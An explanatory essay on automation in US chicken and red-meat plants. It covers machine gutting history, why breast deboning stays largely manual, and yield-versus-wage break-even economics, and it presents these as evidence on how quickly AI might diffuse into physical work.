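# Meat and poultry plants as evidence on how fast AI will spread through the economy

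## How a meat plant works and why economists might study it

Meat and poultry processors slaughter farm animals and turn them into food for shops, restaurants and other manufacturers. Most of the work happens in large plants, where a moving line carries each carcass past a series of machines and workers. Plant owners have been buying machines for decades. Machines now do nearly all the gutting of chickens, but people with knives still do much of the cutting and boning of chickens and most of the finer work on beef. Economists might study this record for evidence on how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) could spread through jobs that involve handling physical things.

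Meat and poultry plants slaughter far more chickens than any other animal. In the United States, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), an agency of the Department of Agriculture, inspects the plants. According to its proposed rule *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), 257 inspected plants slaughtered just over 9.4 billion young chickens in 2024, with a retail value of more than $114 billion. The 148 plants under the agency's newer inspection system handled 94 per cent of the birds and averaged about 60 million each, while the other 109 averaged about 5 million.

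### A chicken's path through the plant

Poultry plants used to do much less to a chicken than they do now. According to ATTRA's *Small-Scale Poultry Processing*, a guide for small American producers, shoppers in the early twentieth century bought live birds and processed them at home, and in the 1930s processors removed only the blood and feathers. As buyers wanted more convenience, plants began gutting the birds, and later cutting and boning them. The number of tasks done in plants has grown even though machines have taken over some of them.

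The industry divides the work into two stages. The first, called first processing, runs from slaughter through gutting, washing and chilling the whole carcass. Workers begin by lifting live birds off a conveyor by hand and hanging them by the feet on shackles, metal hangers that travel along an overhead chain. OSHA's *Poultry Processing Industry eTool*, an online guide from the federal workplace-safety agency, describes killing, scalding, plucking and the removal of feet as largely automated in most plants. An archived page of the same guide, *Receiving & Killing*, describes an attendant who oversees the killing machine and kills any bird it misses. Hot water loosens the feathers, and rotating rubber fingers rub them off. Cobb (2025), a chicken-breeding company's management guide for processors, recommends about three minutes in the water and a minute or less under the fingers.

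Once the feet are off, the carcass moves to a second chain for evisceration, the removal of its internal organs. According to OSHA, most companies now use machines to open the bird, break the neck and cut out the oil gland near the tail, jobs that workers used to do. Some workers still open by hand the birds that the machine misses, and others trim gizzards at a table. Plant employees sort out defective carcasses and a federal inspector checks each bird before a final wash. The carcass then goes into a chiller to bring it below 4°C, which takes nearly two hours for a three-kilogram bird in cold water.

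The choice of chiller affects how much hand work comes next. Birds leave a water tank loose, so workers have to rehang them. Chilling with cold air saves that labour, but the equipment costs more and the carcasses lose weight as they dry, so the plant may have less meat to sell.

Second processing is everything after the chiller. Its functions include cutting the carcass into parts, removing bones and sizing portions (Sams, *Second Processing*). A plant can skip most of this and sell the bird whole. For bone-in parts, workers or machines take off the wings and legs and cut the back away from the breast. Boneless meat takes more work. On a typical hand line, the front half of the bird sits on a moving cone. One worker cuts through the shoulder joint, another pulls the breast meat off the frame, and others remove the tenders (the narrow strips under the breast) and trim away bone and cartilage.

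Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study*, filmed and measured workers at 11 American plants. They studied hanging live birds, rehanging carcasses after the chiller, loading cones, cutting shoulders, pulling breasts, removing tenders, boning thighs, trimming, packing and stacking boxes. Only the first of these jobs comes before the chiller. They chose jobs that strain the hands and arms, so the list does not cover all the work in a plant, but people did each of these jobs at most or all of the plants.

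| Stage | Mostly machines | Mostly people |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival and slaughter | Killing, scalding, plucking, removing feet | Hanging live birds, catching the machine's misses |
| Gutting and chilling | Opening the bird, drawing the organs, washing, chilling | Backup cutting, trimming gizzards, sorting carcasses, rehanging after a water chiller |
| Cutting into parts | Cutting up evenly sized birds in high-volume plants | Birds that are damaged or the wrong size |
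| Boning | Some breast lines and some leg lines | Shoulder cuts, pulling breasts, boning thighs, trimming |
| Packing | Conveying and weighing | Filling bags and boxes, stacking |

Few people work on the gutting line. *Poultry Processing Line Speeds* puts the share at 2 per cent of employees in a modernised plant. It comes from Chicken Check In, an information site of the chicken industry's trade association, which wants faster gutting lines and has a reason to play down how many workers they affect. The general picture is not in dispute, though. *The Need for Speed* (Pugliese, 2023), a staff briefing for the US International Trade Commission, also contrasts a highly automated gutting line with a less automated area where workers cut and bone.

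Workers are concentrated in boning because it is slower than gutting when done by hand. According to Cobb, hand boning lines run at 20 to 70 birds a minute, depending on the cut. A plant that guts 140 birds a minute and bones all of them by hand needs two to seven boning lines, each with its own crew.

### Hogs and cattle

Red-meat plants follow the same order of slaughter, gutting, chilling and cutting, except that a saw splits the carcass down the backbone into two sides. The animals differ much more than the steps do. In the plants that Harris-Adamson and colleagues visited, the average bird weighed 7.6 pounds in one group of plants and 9.1 in another. Imbornone (2026), in *Slaughterhouse Flash Drive*, quotes Jonathan Cook, general manager of the Australian robot maker Intelligent Robotics, as saying that a beef line has to handle a 160-pound side one second, an 800-pound side the next,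 and everything in between. Those are surely the extremes, and Cook has a commercial interest in automation, but Imbornone also reports that even two cattle from the same origin can differ by hundreds of pounds. Hogs are far heavier than chickens but vary less in size than cattle, and pork, like poultry, has become increasingly automated over decades. Cook considers beef the least automated of the meats, partly because of the variation in size.

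Larger animals are cut into more pieces. A chicken is cut into a few pieces, while a side of beef is cut first into large sections such as the brisket, rib and chuck, and then into dozens of steaks, roasts and trimmings. Tønnesen (2025), an executive at the equipment maker Frontmatec, points out in *Smart Robots and AI Make the Cut in Meat Processing* that some markets want boneless cuts and others want the bone left in, so a machine built for one pattern may be no use for another. Tønnesen says the usual crew for cutting and boning is 60 to 80 people.

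Beef plants can be very large employers. Tyson Foods' plant in Lexington, Nebraska, had 3,200 jobs in a town of 11,000 when the company announced it would close the plant. But a beef plant handles far fewer carcasses than a chicken plant, and each is worth far more. The cost of a machine is therefore spread over fewer cuts, and a bad cut wastes more money.

### Yield, line speed and two kinds of machine

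Yield is the share of saleable meat that a plant recovers from a carcass. Processors check it with a scrape test. In Cobb's version, someone takes ten consecutive breast frames off the end of a boning line, weighs them, scrapes off all the remaining meat and weighs the scrapings. If the ten frames weigh five kilograms and the scrapings weigh 100 grams, then 2 per cent of what the plant was about to treat as bone was meat. FSIS puts American production of young chickens in 2024 at about 47 billion pounds and the average retail price at $2.43 a pound, so one per cent of the weight is worth more than $1.1 billion a year at retail. Plants earn less than the retail price, but a machine that saves them wages can still lose money if it leaves slightly more meat on the bone.

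Line speed is the number of carcasses that pass a point on the line, per minute for birds and per hour for hogs. The general legal limit for American chicken plants under the newer inspection system is 140 birds a minute, or one every 0.43 seconds. FSIS inspectors check the speed where they examine the carcasses, at the end of the gutting line, so the figure does not show how fast workers further down are cutting. For that, Harris-Adamson and colleagues use the piece rate, the number of birds or parts that one worker handles per minute. If a cone line carries 40 birds a minute and four people share the shoulder cut, each cuts ten a minute. If eight people share it, each cuts five at the same line speed.

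Fixed automation means machines that repeat one set motion, with at most a few adjustments for size. Many machines that cut up chickens work this way. An operator sets a target weight, and the machine works properly on carcasses within about 20 per cent of it, according to Cobb. A machine set to 2.5 kilograms can take birds from 2 to 3 kilograms, and the rest should go to a hand line. For beef sides, the same tolerance around 480 pounds, the midpoint of Cook's range, would cover 384 to 576 pounds and leave out a good part of that range.

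An adaptive robot uses visual or touch sensing to change its motion for each carcass. Tønnesen describes one that splits carcasses. A laser scans the carcass, software builds a three-dimensional image, and the robot adjusts its position, cutting pressure and blade speed so that the saw runs down the middle of the backbone without splintering it. A similar system for removing the chine bone (part of the backbone left on the meat) can also recognise a damaged carcass and leave it alone, where a fixed machine would cut it anyway and spoil the piece. Tønnesen acknowledges that some plants keep fixed machines because robots have difficulty matching their pace. The distinction between fixed machines and adaptive robots is not perfectly sharp, because much new chicken equipment measures each bird with a camera, a laser or a mechanical gauge and resets itself.

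### Diffusion, takeoff and the question

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first use to most of those who could use it. Three points along the way are a working prototype, a first sale and common use. A prototype shows that a machine can do the task, perhaps on selected carcasses with its designers standing by. A first sale shows that one plant expects to profit from it. A machine is in common use when most of the plants that could benefit run it on ordinary animals, shift after shift, and their own mechanics maintain it. Many years can separate these points, and some machines never get from one to the next. Announcements tend to come at the prototype and the first sale, but a technology does little for an industry's total output before it reaches common use. The machine that opens chickens reached common use long ago. The robot that Intelligent Robotics developed in 2023 to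 saw beef sides into sections works in some plants, where people still make the smaller cuts.

How common a machine is depends on what one counts. If all 148 American chicken plants under the newer inspection system bought a machine and no other plant did, 58 per cent of plants would have it, but those plants slaughter 94 per cent of the birds. A plant that owns a machine may also use it only for evenly sized birds and process the rest by hand. The share of the work that machines do matters more for economic growth than the share of firms that own one.

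In discussions of AI, "economic takeoff" means that AI causes a lasting rise in economic growth to rates far above those of the past century. US output has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year over the long run, which doubles the economy in a little under 25 years. At 20 per cent a year, it would double in less than four. Growth that fast would require AI to raise output across most of the economy, and much of the economy consists of people moving, cutting, fixing and assembling things. Growth models differ on how much a few manual tasks that are hard to automate can hold back total output.

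Meat plants are useful to study because many of the usual reasons for slow automation are missing. Workers repeat the same few motions thousands of times a shift, and managers can measure the result in birds per minute and grams of meat left on the bone. Employers have trouble filling the jobs, which gives them a reason to buy machines beyond saving on wages. Engineers have worked on the problem for a long time, and several companies sell equipment for it. Chicken plants also allow something close to a controlled comparison, because the same firm, processing the same bird in the same building, has automated some tasks and kept people on others. Tasks that are still manual after decades of funding, engineering and willing buyers may help economists judge how fast AI will change physical work.

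On a pessimistic reading of the evidence from meat plants, a working machine takes a long time to come into common use even when everyone involved wants it, and better software shortens only part of that process. This inference could be wrong if earlier machines spread slowly because they lacked the ability to see and adjust that AI now supplies. It could also fail to apply to other industries, because meat is wet, soft and different in every animal, and machines may take over work with boxes or metal parts much sooner.

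## Gutting chickens by machine

In the 1960s, workers in American poultry plants still gutted chickens by hand. USDA engineers watched the work in more than 30 plants and published their findings in 1962. Workers cut off the feet and the oil gland, hung each bird by its legs, cut around the vent (the opening under the tail), slit the belly and pulled out the organs. After a federal inspector examined the bird, other workers removed the heart and liver, split and peeled the gizzard, and took out the lungs, the windpipe and the crop, a pouch in the neck that holds feed. Then they wrapped the edible organs and put them back in the carcass. Plants had a few small machines, such as a vacuum nozzle for lungs, but a person handled the bird at nearly every step.

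According to USDA's *Efficiency in Poultry Evisceration and Inspection Operations* (1968), by the engineer Rex Childs, one worker could open the bodies of 39 birds a minute, pull the organs out of 14, or remove and clean the gizzards of 12. On the most efficient lines Childs modelled, the crew gutted about 80 birds per worker per hour. At that rate, a line running at 140 birds a minute, the general American limit today, would need about 105 workers.

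### How an automatic line works

Workers used to move each carcass from the plucking chain to the gutting chain, but machines can now do this. The National Provisioner, a meat-industry magazine, describes one made by Meyn that replaces these workers.

Most gutting machines are carousels. The chain bends around a turning drum that carries a ring of identical tools, and each tool travels with one bird for part of the circle, so the bird never has to stop. As the drum turns, a fixed track called a cam pushes each tool into its bird and pulls the tool back out.

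The first carousel drills out the vent and opens the belly. A blade that cuts straight across can nick the intestine and spill its contents. The manufacturer Stork, now part of JBT Marel, built a blade that follows the curve of the pelvic bone instead, according to JBT Marel's *Evisceration innovations start at Stork/Marel* (2022).

On the next carousel, a long spoon enters the opening, slides along the inside of the body wall and pulls out the organs in one connected bundle, which the industry calls a pack. The spoon also has to loosen the crop. If the crop tears off, feed can spill onto the carcass, and if it stays anchored in the neck, the pack can fall back into the body. Stork's shackles hold the bird at a slant so the pack is less likely to touch and soil the bird's back.

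On many modern lines, a machine then moves the organ pack to a separate shackle on a second chain. The two chains run in step, so the inspector sees each carcass with its organs and can reject both. Other machines separate the heart, liver and gizzard, break and remove the neck, clean out the body and wash the carcass. The order of these steps varies. In the patent *Machine for eviscerating and displaying poultry for inspection*, the organs stay with the carcass until the inspector has seen them.

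Inspection became faster without being automated. In 1968 an inspector handled every bird, felt the leg for bone disease, felt the liver between finger and thumb, and looked inside the body. Childs put the rate on a typical large line at 20 birds a minute per inspector, so a line running at 140 birds a minute would have needed seven inspectors. According to FSIS, the newer system saves inspectors time because plant employees have already sorted and trimmed the carcasses.

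Gutting machines are faster than people because many tools work at once. According to JBT Marel's *50 years of evisceration innovation* (2026), current systems gut 15,000 birds an hour, or 250 a minute, with 24 tools. Each tool therefore takes almost six seconds per bird, while Childs's workers pulled out the organs in a little over four seconds.

### Fifty years of machines

Stork launched its first automatic eviscerator, the P40, in the 1970s. The company's 2022 history gives the year as 1971, but its 2026 history says 50 years ago, or about 1976. Meyn brought out a competing machine in the same decade, according to the trade magazine Food Engineering. Breakdowns were evidently a concern, since an early patent, *Poultry eviscerating apparatus*, includes a way to route birds around a stopped machine so that several workers can gut them by hand while mechanics repair it.

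The table follows Stork's machines, using the two company histories.

| Launch | Machine | Top speed, birds a minute | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | P40 | 67 | Pulled out the organs mechanically, with 40 tools |
| Late 1980s | Later P series | 133 | Twice the speed with 24 tools |
| 1993 | Nu-Tech | 133 | Moved organs to a separate chain; could harvest giblets (the edible organs) automatically |
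| 2004 | Nuova | 250 in current versions | Took heavier birds; harvested hearts and livers separately |

Launch dates are easier to find than figures for how many plants bought the machines. Stork's engineers had to overcome what the company calls the conservatism of an industry that had always gutted by hand. In the 1990s some big manufacturers were still selling simpler machines that pulled out the organs without loosening the crop. JBT Marel says Nu-Tech became an everyday sight in most major markets. The full system therefore probably came into common use in the late 1990s or the 2000s, at least two decades after the first machine. Even then, not every plant had it. In 2016 Marel was marketing a version for processors in emerging markets who did not need the highest speeds (eFeedLink, 2016). In 2026 the company wrote only that "many" plants harvest giblets automatically.

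WATTAgNet, a poultry trade publication, reported in 2017 that gutting departments that used to need 100 or more workers might now need fewer than 20. It named no plants, but its figure of 100 or more is consistent with Childs's 1968 rates, at which a line of 140 birds a minute would need 105 workers. If 20 people now run such a line, each handles 420 birds an hour, about five times the 1968 figure. At the 1968 rate, gutting the 9.4 billion young chickens that American plants slaughtered in 2024 would have taken about 59,000 full-time workers.

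Plants achieved most of this with purely mechanical equipment. Stork's successor began replacing the handwheels and levers on its eviscerator with a touchscreen in 2022, about 50 years after the machines went on sale.

### The jobs that people kept

WATTAgNet listed the first-processing jobs that people still did in 2017: hanging live birds, inspecting and trimming carcasses, testing quality and adjusting the machines. Trimmers find and cut away defects that differ from bird to bird. Hanging is the same motion every time, but a live bird is hard for a machine to hold.

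In the plants that Harris-Adamson and colleagues visited in 2023 and 2024, six to eight people on average hung birds on each line, each hanging 25 to 28 birds a minute. At about eight pounds a bird, each worker lifted roughly 12,000 pounds an hour.

Engineers have tried to build machines that hang live chickens on shackles. Higgins (2003), in *Engineering R&D*, interviewed Kok-Meng Lee, a professor at Georgia Tech who had worked on a hanging machine since 1997. Lee thought copying the human hand was the wrong approach. In his design, birds rode in single file down a gentle slope under dim blue light, which chickens see poorly. A camera used the red comb to tell which way each bird faced. Two drums with flexible rubber fingers then held the body and moved it at a different speed from the feet, so the feet reached the shackle in the right position.

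Each step was difficult. A bird might be sitting or standing, and facing either way. The fingers had to be stiff enough to hold it without bruising the meat. The red of the comb varied between batches, so the team had to show the camera samples from each one. The machine handled 160 to 180 birds a minute, and Lee hoped to have it on the market within two years. More than 20 years later, people were still hanging the birds in the plants that Harris-Adamson and colleagues studied. A hanging machine would also save much less than gutting machines did, because it would replace six to eight people on a line instead of a hundred. Some plants now stun the birds with gas before hanging, which makes the job easier, but people still do it.

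The other large hanging job, rehanging carcasses after the water chiller, takes three to five people per line. A Georgia Tech researcher wrote in The National Provisioner that his group had spent years building machines to do this. The machines worked, but they took up a lot of floor space and none suited the processing companies. He came to think the group had been working on the wrong problem and should have asked why plants let go of the bird in the first place.

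His point helps explain why machines handle the bird while it is shackled and people still work where it is loose. A shackle holds the bird in the same position for the machine every time. *Higher Welfare, Biosecurity and Yields through Turkey Processing Automation*, from The Poultry Site, describes a Meyn turkey line where a bird on the shackle goes from stunning to the gutting line without human help, and machines then gut it with little or no help.

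Those are also the points where AI might help. According to Food Processing's *AI-powered robotic advances for chicken processing* (2026), researchers in Arkansas have built a two-jawed gripper, ChicGrasp, that uses cameras and learns by imitating human movements. It picks up a carcass by the legs and hangs it on a shackle. It handles only birds that are already dead, so it does not address the problem Lee faced.

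### Why gutting suited machines

A chicken's organs sit in a firm-walled cavity and hold together well enough to come out in one piece. The spoon has to follow the wall to the far end of the body and back. It does not have to separate meat from bone, the task that makes boning a breast difficult.

A slightly wrong movement also wastes little meat. For the 1962 study, engineers weighed the oil glands that workers had cut out by hand. A good cut removed about 2 grams and a careless one 3 to 4 grams, so poor work at that stage lost a gram or two per bird. Livers and other giblets are worth something, and Stork promoted its later machines partly on how many they saved, but they are a small part of the bird.

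Torn intestines are a more serious error, because the contents soil the meat. According to Childs, when a crew opened birds or pulled out organs badly, inspectors needed longer to check for contamination, especially along the lower back, and if the problem continued they made the plant slow the line. The plant lost time and had to pay for trimming, but it could usually still sell most of the bird. Early machines were easier to accept because workers could clean up after the machines' mistakes.

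### Birds that fit the machine

The shackle puts each bird in the same place, but a machine that repeats one motion also needs birds of about the same size. Farmers and breeders keep the chickens in a flock similar by using the same breeding stock, hatching them at about the same time, raising them on the same feed in the same house and sending them to slaughter together. American chickens range from under 4 pounds to over 9, but one plant usually aims for a single size, with smaller birds going to fast-food and rotisserie buyers and larger ones to boneless meat.

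Plants typically set the machine's position for the larger birds, so in a flock of uneven sizes the small ones hang out of line with the tools. The blade or spoon may then miss the right spot and tear the gut or leave organs behind. Workers have to open, clean or trim these birds by hand, and enough such birds will slow the whole line.

Gary McMurray, who led food-processing research at Georgia Tech's research institute, used gutting as an example when he explained his work on boning robots to The National Provisioner. He argued that it would be much better to adapt the eviscerator's spoon to a shorter bird than to lengthen the bird. For most of the machine's history, though, the industry has supplied birds of the right length instead. The weight tolerance for cutting machines in Cobb's guide is some evidence of this, since a breeding company has good reason to care about such limits if its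 customers choose birds partly for how well they run through machines.

Machines were one reason the industry raised uniform birds, but other reasons may have come first. American production of meat chickens rose from 143 million birds in 1940 to about 2 billion in 1961, roughly a decade before the first P40. Farmers were already raising a standard product by then, and buyers wanted predictable sizes. This uniformity made gutting machines practical, and the machines gave the industry another reason to maintain it.

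Newer machines can handle more variation in bird size. The Nuova's cam is cone-shaped so that it can take heavier carcasses. In 2016, according to eFeedLink, Marel advertised that its emerging-market model compensated for differences in bird size with no change of settings. If that holds in daily use, uniform size matters less than it did. But ten years later Marel was still advertising quick changes of settings between flocks on its newest eviscerator, which suggests that plants still do better when the birds on the line are close in size.

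## Taking the meat off a chicken's bones

A boning machine that strays slightly from its path leaves breast meat on the frame or cuts into bone, while a similar error by a gutting machine wastes a gram or two of meat. Manufacturers have sold machines for boning chicken breasts since about the early 1990s, and European plants rely on them almost entirely, but most American plants still use workers with knives.

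### The cone line

Workers on the cone line bone the front half of the chicken (the breast, wings and upper back) by hand. The shoulder cut comes first and takes the most skill. The knife has to pass between the upper wing bone and the coracoid, a bone that braces the shoulder against the breastbone. *Towards Automated Chicken Deboning via Learning-based Dynamically-Adaptive 6-DoF Multi-Material Cutting* (Yang, Hu and Ravichandar, Georgia Tech, 2025) describes the ends of these bones as roughly spherical and surrounded by tendon, muscle and skin. Workers cannot see the gap, so they find it by feel. Georgia Tech noted in its 2023 announcement of a federal grant for deboning research that people can tell when a knife hits bone.

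Yang and colleagues estimate that workers in each plant make the shoulder cut on about 300,000 chickens a day, in rooms kept between 4 and 10°C. *AI Robotic Automation Key to Poultry Processing Evolution*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives a pace of 35 to 40 birds a minute. That is probably the speed of a whole line rather than one cutter, since it falls within Cobb's range for hand lines and several people usually share the cut.

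A cut too far from the joint leaves meat on the frame, and a cut too close shaves off bone or cartilage. Bone fragments can hurt people who eat the meat, and they count as foreign material in a product sold as boneless. In *Smarter cutting and deboning* (Fuhrman, 2011), Douglas Smith, a poultry scientist at North Carolina State University, says that meat comes off the ribs more cleanly if the plant bones the bird before the meat has fully aged. But the meat is then tougher, and a small bone called the fan bone tends to snap off with the fillet.

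Finding a bone fragment inside a fillet is difficult, so McMurray's group at Georgia Tech tried checking the carcass instead. They shone infrared light through the cone from inside the bird and used cameras on the outside to check that every bone was still in place. The same images could show how much meat the crew had left on the carcass.

### Machines that measure the bird

The first deboning machines made the same cuts on every bird, so the results varied with the bird's size. Newer ones adjust their cuts to each bird. Oliver Hahn, who runs the American poultry business of the German manufacturer BAADER, described how in WATT PoultryUSA's *The new generation of automated deboning machines*, a 2018 survey of four manufacturers. The machine measures the width of the bird or its shoulders, software estimates the rest of the skeleton from that, and the blades move to match, all within milliseconds.

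The machine estimates where the joint is from the bird's width and doesn't locate the joint itself. If two birds have the same width but slightly different joints, the blades cut both the same way, so this is still fixed automation. One exception is a Foodmate leg machine, which X-rays each leg and cuts around the actual knee.

The table gives the manufacturers' own figures, which come from WATT PoultryUSA and from BAADER.

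| Machine | Part | Allowance for size | Pieces a minute | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAADER 656 | Front half | Measures each one | 100, or 50 with wings on | About 45% less |
| Meyn Rapid M4.1 | Breast | One setting covers a wide range of weights | 117 | 33 fewer full-time workers |
| Foodmate Ultimate | Whole leg | X-rays each one | 100 | About 50% less |
| BAADER 661 | Front half | Measures each one | 70 | Four workers on the machine |

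BAADER's *Customized for the American Market* (2023) describes the last of these machines. Two workers load front halves onto saddles. The machine centres and clamps each one, skins it, measures it, scrapes the meat loose and cuts the fillets. The front half then travels back to the upper level, where workers pull off the fillets and tenders by hand. BAADER kept this step manual so that plants could control quality and yield themselves. Optional attachments do some of the pulling and halve the crew.

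Like other fixed machines, these cut damaged carcasses, such as one with a wing missing, and workers have to repair the result. Many systems also need people to load them, so Georgia Tech has been training a robot to pick up front halves and put them on cones. Mechanics need time to learn the equipment too. Mike Bliss, vice president of operations at the American turkey processor Butterball, said in Fuhrman (2017), *Benefits of automated cutting and deboning*, that the company took 12 to 18 months to fine-tune its deboning machines.

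### How much meat the machines leave

Jeyam Subbiah, a food scientist at the University of Arkansas, says that people leave about 13 per cent of the meat on the bones and machines leave 16 to 17 per cent. He does not say which machines or cuts the figures cover. He directs the research project that the 2023 grant pays for, which aims to improve on existing machines.

The manufacturers have the opposite interest, yet all four companies in the 2018 survey agreed that their machines could not match a high-performing crew. Larry Campbell, a sales executive at Marel, said, "A machine will never do as good a job as a human will", but added that a machine does the same work every hour of every day. Hahn argued that a skilled worker would beat the best machine over a short period, but that the machine's yield would be comparable over a longer one, because plants keep losing trained workers and replacing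 them with new ones. If Hahn is right, Subbiah's comparison may overstate people's advantage over machines. The relevant comparison for a plant is with its actual crew, including new hires.

Butterball's yields rose after it bought machines, which Bliss attributes to precise cuts and to a scale that sorts the carcasses by weight before they reach the machines. The birds were turkeys, and Bliss was describing his own company's purchase, but his account suggests that a plant can recover some of the lost yield by sorting birds carefully.

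Smith said in 2011 that automated lines also usually left more bones in the meat than well-trained workers on a cone line did.

### Wages against meat

A plant that replaces a crew with a machine saves wages and loses meat. The largest loss it can accept is:

Break-even yield loss = (labour saved − machine running cost) ÷ (pounds of breast meat × price per pound)

Suppose a large plant bones 130 million pounds of breast meat a year and sells it at $2.50 a pound, and that machines replace 40 workers who each cost $79,000 a year with benefits. All four numbers are assumptions. The plant saves $3.16 million in labour on meat worth $325 million. If the machines cost nothing to run, losing an extra 1 per cent or so of the meat cancels the saving. If they cost $500,000 a year to run, an extra loss of about 0.8 per cent cancels it.

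Forty workers is probably too few for that much meat, though. Meyn's figures for its breast machine allow a better estimate. At 117 birds a minute for one eight-hour shift, 260 days a year, the machine would process 14.6 million birds. Young American chickens averaged 6.67 pounds alive in May 2026 (USDA 2026). If a quarter of that weight is breast meat, the machine handles about 24 million pounds, worth $61 million at the same assumed price. The 33 workers it replaces would cost $2.6 million, so the break-even loss is 4.3 per cent. If Meyn's 33 workers are spread over two shifts, the machine handles twice the meat for the same saving, which halves the break-even loss.

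| Case | Labour saved | Value of breast meat | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant, 40 workers | $3.2 million | $325 million | 1.0% |
| One Meyn machine, one shift, 33 workers | $2.6 million | $61 million | 4.3% |
| Same machine, 33 workers over two shifts | $2.6 million | $122 million | 2.1% |
| One shift, meat at $1.50 a pound | $2.6 million | $37 million | 7.1% |

The break-even loss depends heavily on the price of chicken, because wasted meat costs a plant less when the price is low. Wholesale chicken prices fell by about 40 per cent between May and December 2025, and a fall of that size raises the break-even loss from 4.3 to about 7 per cent.

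With one shift, the machine saves about 18 cents of labour per chicken. If Subbiah's figures apply to the breast, it also leaves roughly one ounce more meat on the bone than the crew does, and an ounce of breast meat is worth about 16 cents. The labour saving would barely cover the lost meat, with almost nothing left to pay for maintenance or the machine itself. These rough estimates suggest that a modest change in wages, prices or the quality of the crew could reverse the choice.

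Ai-Ping Hu, the Georgia Tech engineer who leads much of its deboning work and co-wrote the 2025 paper, told ASME that losing 1 per cent of yield costs a plant about $1.5 million a year. On the assumptions above, 1 per cent of the breast meat from a plant's 60 million birds would be worth $2.5 million. Hu's figure may be lower because it is old, since he had already given it in an earlier article in The National Provisioner. At $1.5 million per point, the savings from replacing 40 workers would cover a yield loss of about 2 per cent.

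### Plants that went back to knives

Sanderson Farms, a large chicken company in Mississippi, installed machines for boning breasts in the mid-1990s and later went back to boning them by hand. Brian Williams, its director of processing, told Fuhrman in 2017 that the lost yield cost more than the machines saved.

Other companies besides Sanderson also went back from machines to people, although the accounts do not name them. In 2011 Brad Williams, operations manager at a Wayne Farms chicken plant in Georgia, said that many operations had switched to fully automated systems and then returned to the cone line. Hu told The National Provisioner in 2018 that plants ran the machines for a few years, found that they left too much meat on the carcass, and put people back. Hu is developing a competing technology, but Williams had no machine to sell. None of the accounts includes the number of plants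 that switched back.

McMurray's explanation in 2011 fits the break-even formula. When the economy was strong, he said, plants wanted to produce as much as possible and worried about finding workers. After the downturn, yield mattered more, and processors moved back towards manual lines. He expected yield to remain the main factor in the choice, and he called any labour saving "icing on the cake" once a machine could recover enough meat.

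By 2017 labour was scarce again, and Sanderson started a new trial of breast machines that September. Williams said that manufacturers were promising yields similar to those from hand boning, and that better cameras for grading and sizing would help the company feed the machines more uniform front halves. But Sanderson's plants were fully staffed, so it did not have to accept an inadequate machine.

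The pandemic made staffing harder. Brian Kiepper, a poultry scientist at the University of Georgia, said in Pellegrini's 2021 trade article *Knives out* that early automated systems yielded less meat than hand crews. He said the gap had narrowed, and that a plant could lose some meat by using a machine and still come out ahead in that labour market. The article gives the usual speed of automated lines as 7,500 birds an hour, or 125 a minute, about three times the pace of a hand line.

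Simon Langhorn, who manages customer accounts at Marel, said in 2018 that some of his customers ran machines and hand lines side by side. They bought less equipment and kept more of the yield than they would have with machines alone, and the machines meant they didn't have to run a sixth or seventh day when they were short of staff.

### Where plants use machines now

Plants adopted machines for boning legs and thighs well before they trusted machines to bone breasts. McMurray thought dark meat was a more structured problem than the front half of the bird. Sanderson had dark-meat machines at many of its plants by 2017 and was pleased with them. Hahn told the trade magazine Meat+Poultry in about 2021 that automated boning of legs and thighs had mostly caught on, but that many processors still believed people did better on breasts. In the same article, a sales executive at Cantrell Gainco,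 which sells a leg-boning machine called the Toridas, said it could get a better yield than hand boning. That is a seller's claim, but none of the four manufacturers in the 2018 survey claimed as much for breasts.

Langhorn estimated in 2018 that the vast majority of American processors still deboned breasts on manual lines and that Europe deboned them almost 100 per cent mechanically. He thought the United States might follow in five or ten years, which would be between 2023 and 2028.

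Figures for 2025 and 2026 are scarce, but indirect evidence suggests that most American plants have not switched to automated deboning. In 2023 and 2024 Harris-Adamson and colleagues found people cutting shoulders at most or all of the 11 plants they studied. Yang and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that expert workers still do the job. *U.S. chicken doubles down on value-add to meet demand*, a January 2026 analysis from CoBank, which lends to farm businesses, reports that chicken companies are replacing labour with automation as they invest in further processing. It counts more than $2.7 billion of investment in capacity and further processing since 2020, but does not say how much went into deboning.

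Europe's adoption shows that the machines work well enough for a whole industry to rely on them. Langhorn said European plants adopted them because they "just can't get the labor". He is a salesman, so his estimate calls for some caution. European plants also have an easier task, because they commonly bone breast caps (breasts with the back already removed), while American plants bone the whole front half. European birds are smaller too. Campbell said that plants outside North America had been boning caps for more than 30 years, and had started because of labour shortages like those American plants now face.

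The size gap between American and European chickens has been growing. According to CoBank, jumbo birds, which average more than 9.3 pounds, rose from 10 per cent of American chickens in 2010 to 29 per cent in 2025. BAADER's engineers built the prototype of the 661 in Germany in 2020 but could not test it there on birds as big as those it was meant for. The finished machine takes birds of up to 11.5 pounds. Hahn said that before 2020 American processors were unwilling to give up yield or quality for automation, and that they had also struggled to find a good machine for big birds.

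Yang and colleagues call reliable, fast automated deboning "largely elusive", but plants across Europe debone chicken by machine. Both can be true if "reliable" means as good as a skilled American crew working on a large front half. European plants accept a result that many American plants do not.

### Georgia Tech's search for a better cut

Georgia Tech has been trying to close the yield gap since the 1990s. In 1999 Wayne Daley, Kok-Meng Lee (who designed the live-bird hanging machine) and two colleagues published a paper on modelling the deboning process. McMurray and others published one on automating the shoulder cut in 2007. In 2012 Hu, McMurray, Daley and two colleagues described a system that used the outside of a bird to predict where the shoulder joint lay, then planned a path for the knife.

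The robot used the prediction to plan for each bird individually, which no commercial machine did. Doug Britton, who manages Georgia Tech's agricultural research programme, wrote in *Automated deboning systems* (2014) that such systems would eventually end hand crews' yield advantage.

Progress was slow. The first prototype worked much more slowly than people, and in 2018 the group was building a version to match the human pace of about 40 birds a minute. The group calculated then that plants would recover the cost of a deboning robot within a year or two. It ran a limited trial of a shoulder-cutting robot in a plant in the summer of 2020, but Hu said in 2021 that the system was not yet ready for commercial launch.

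The federal grant came next, providing $5 million over four years to five institutions, including about $2 million for Georgia Tech. The goal is a system that equals or beats people at the shoulder cut and has run in a plant for at least six months. *Automation, robotics and AI technologies advance meat and poultry operations* (Egan, 2025) still described matching human performance as a goal in June. The project also covers having a worker in a virtual-reality headset, who could be miles away, show a robot where to grasp a bird. The robot would do the rest and learn from the guidance.

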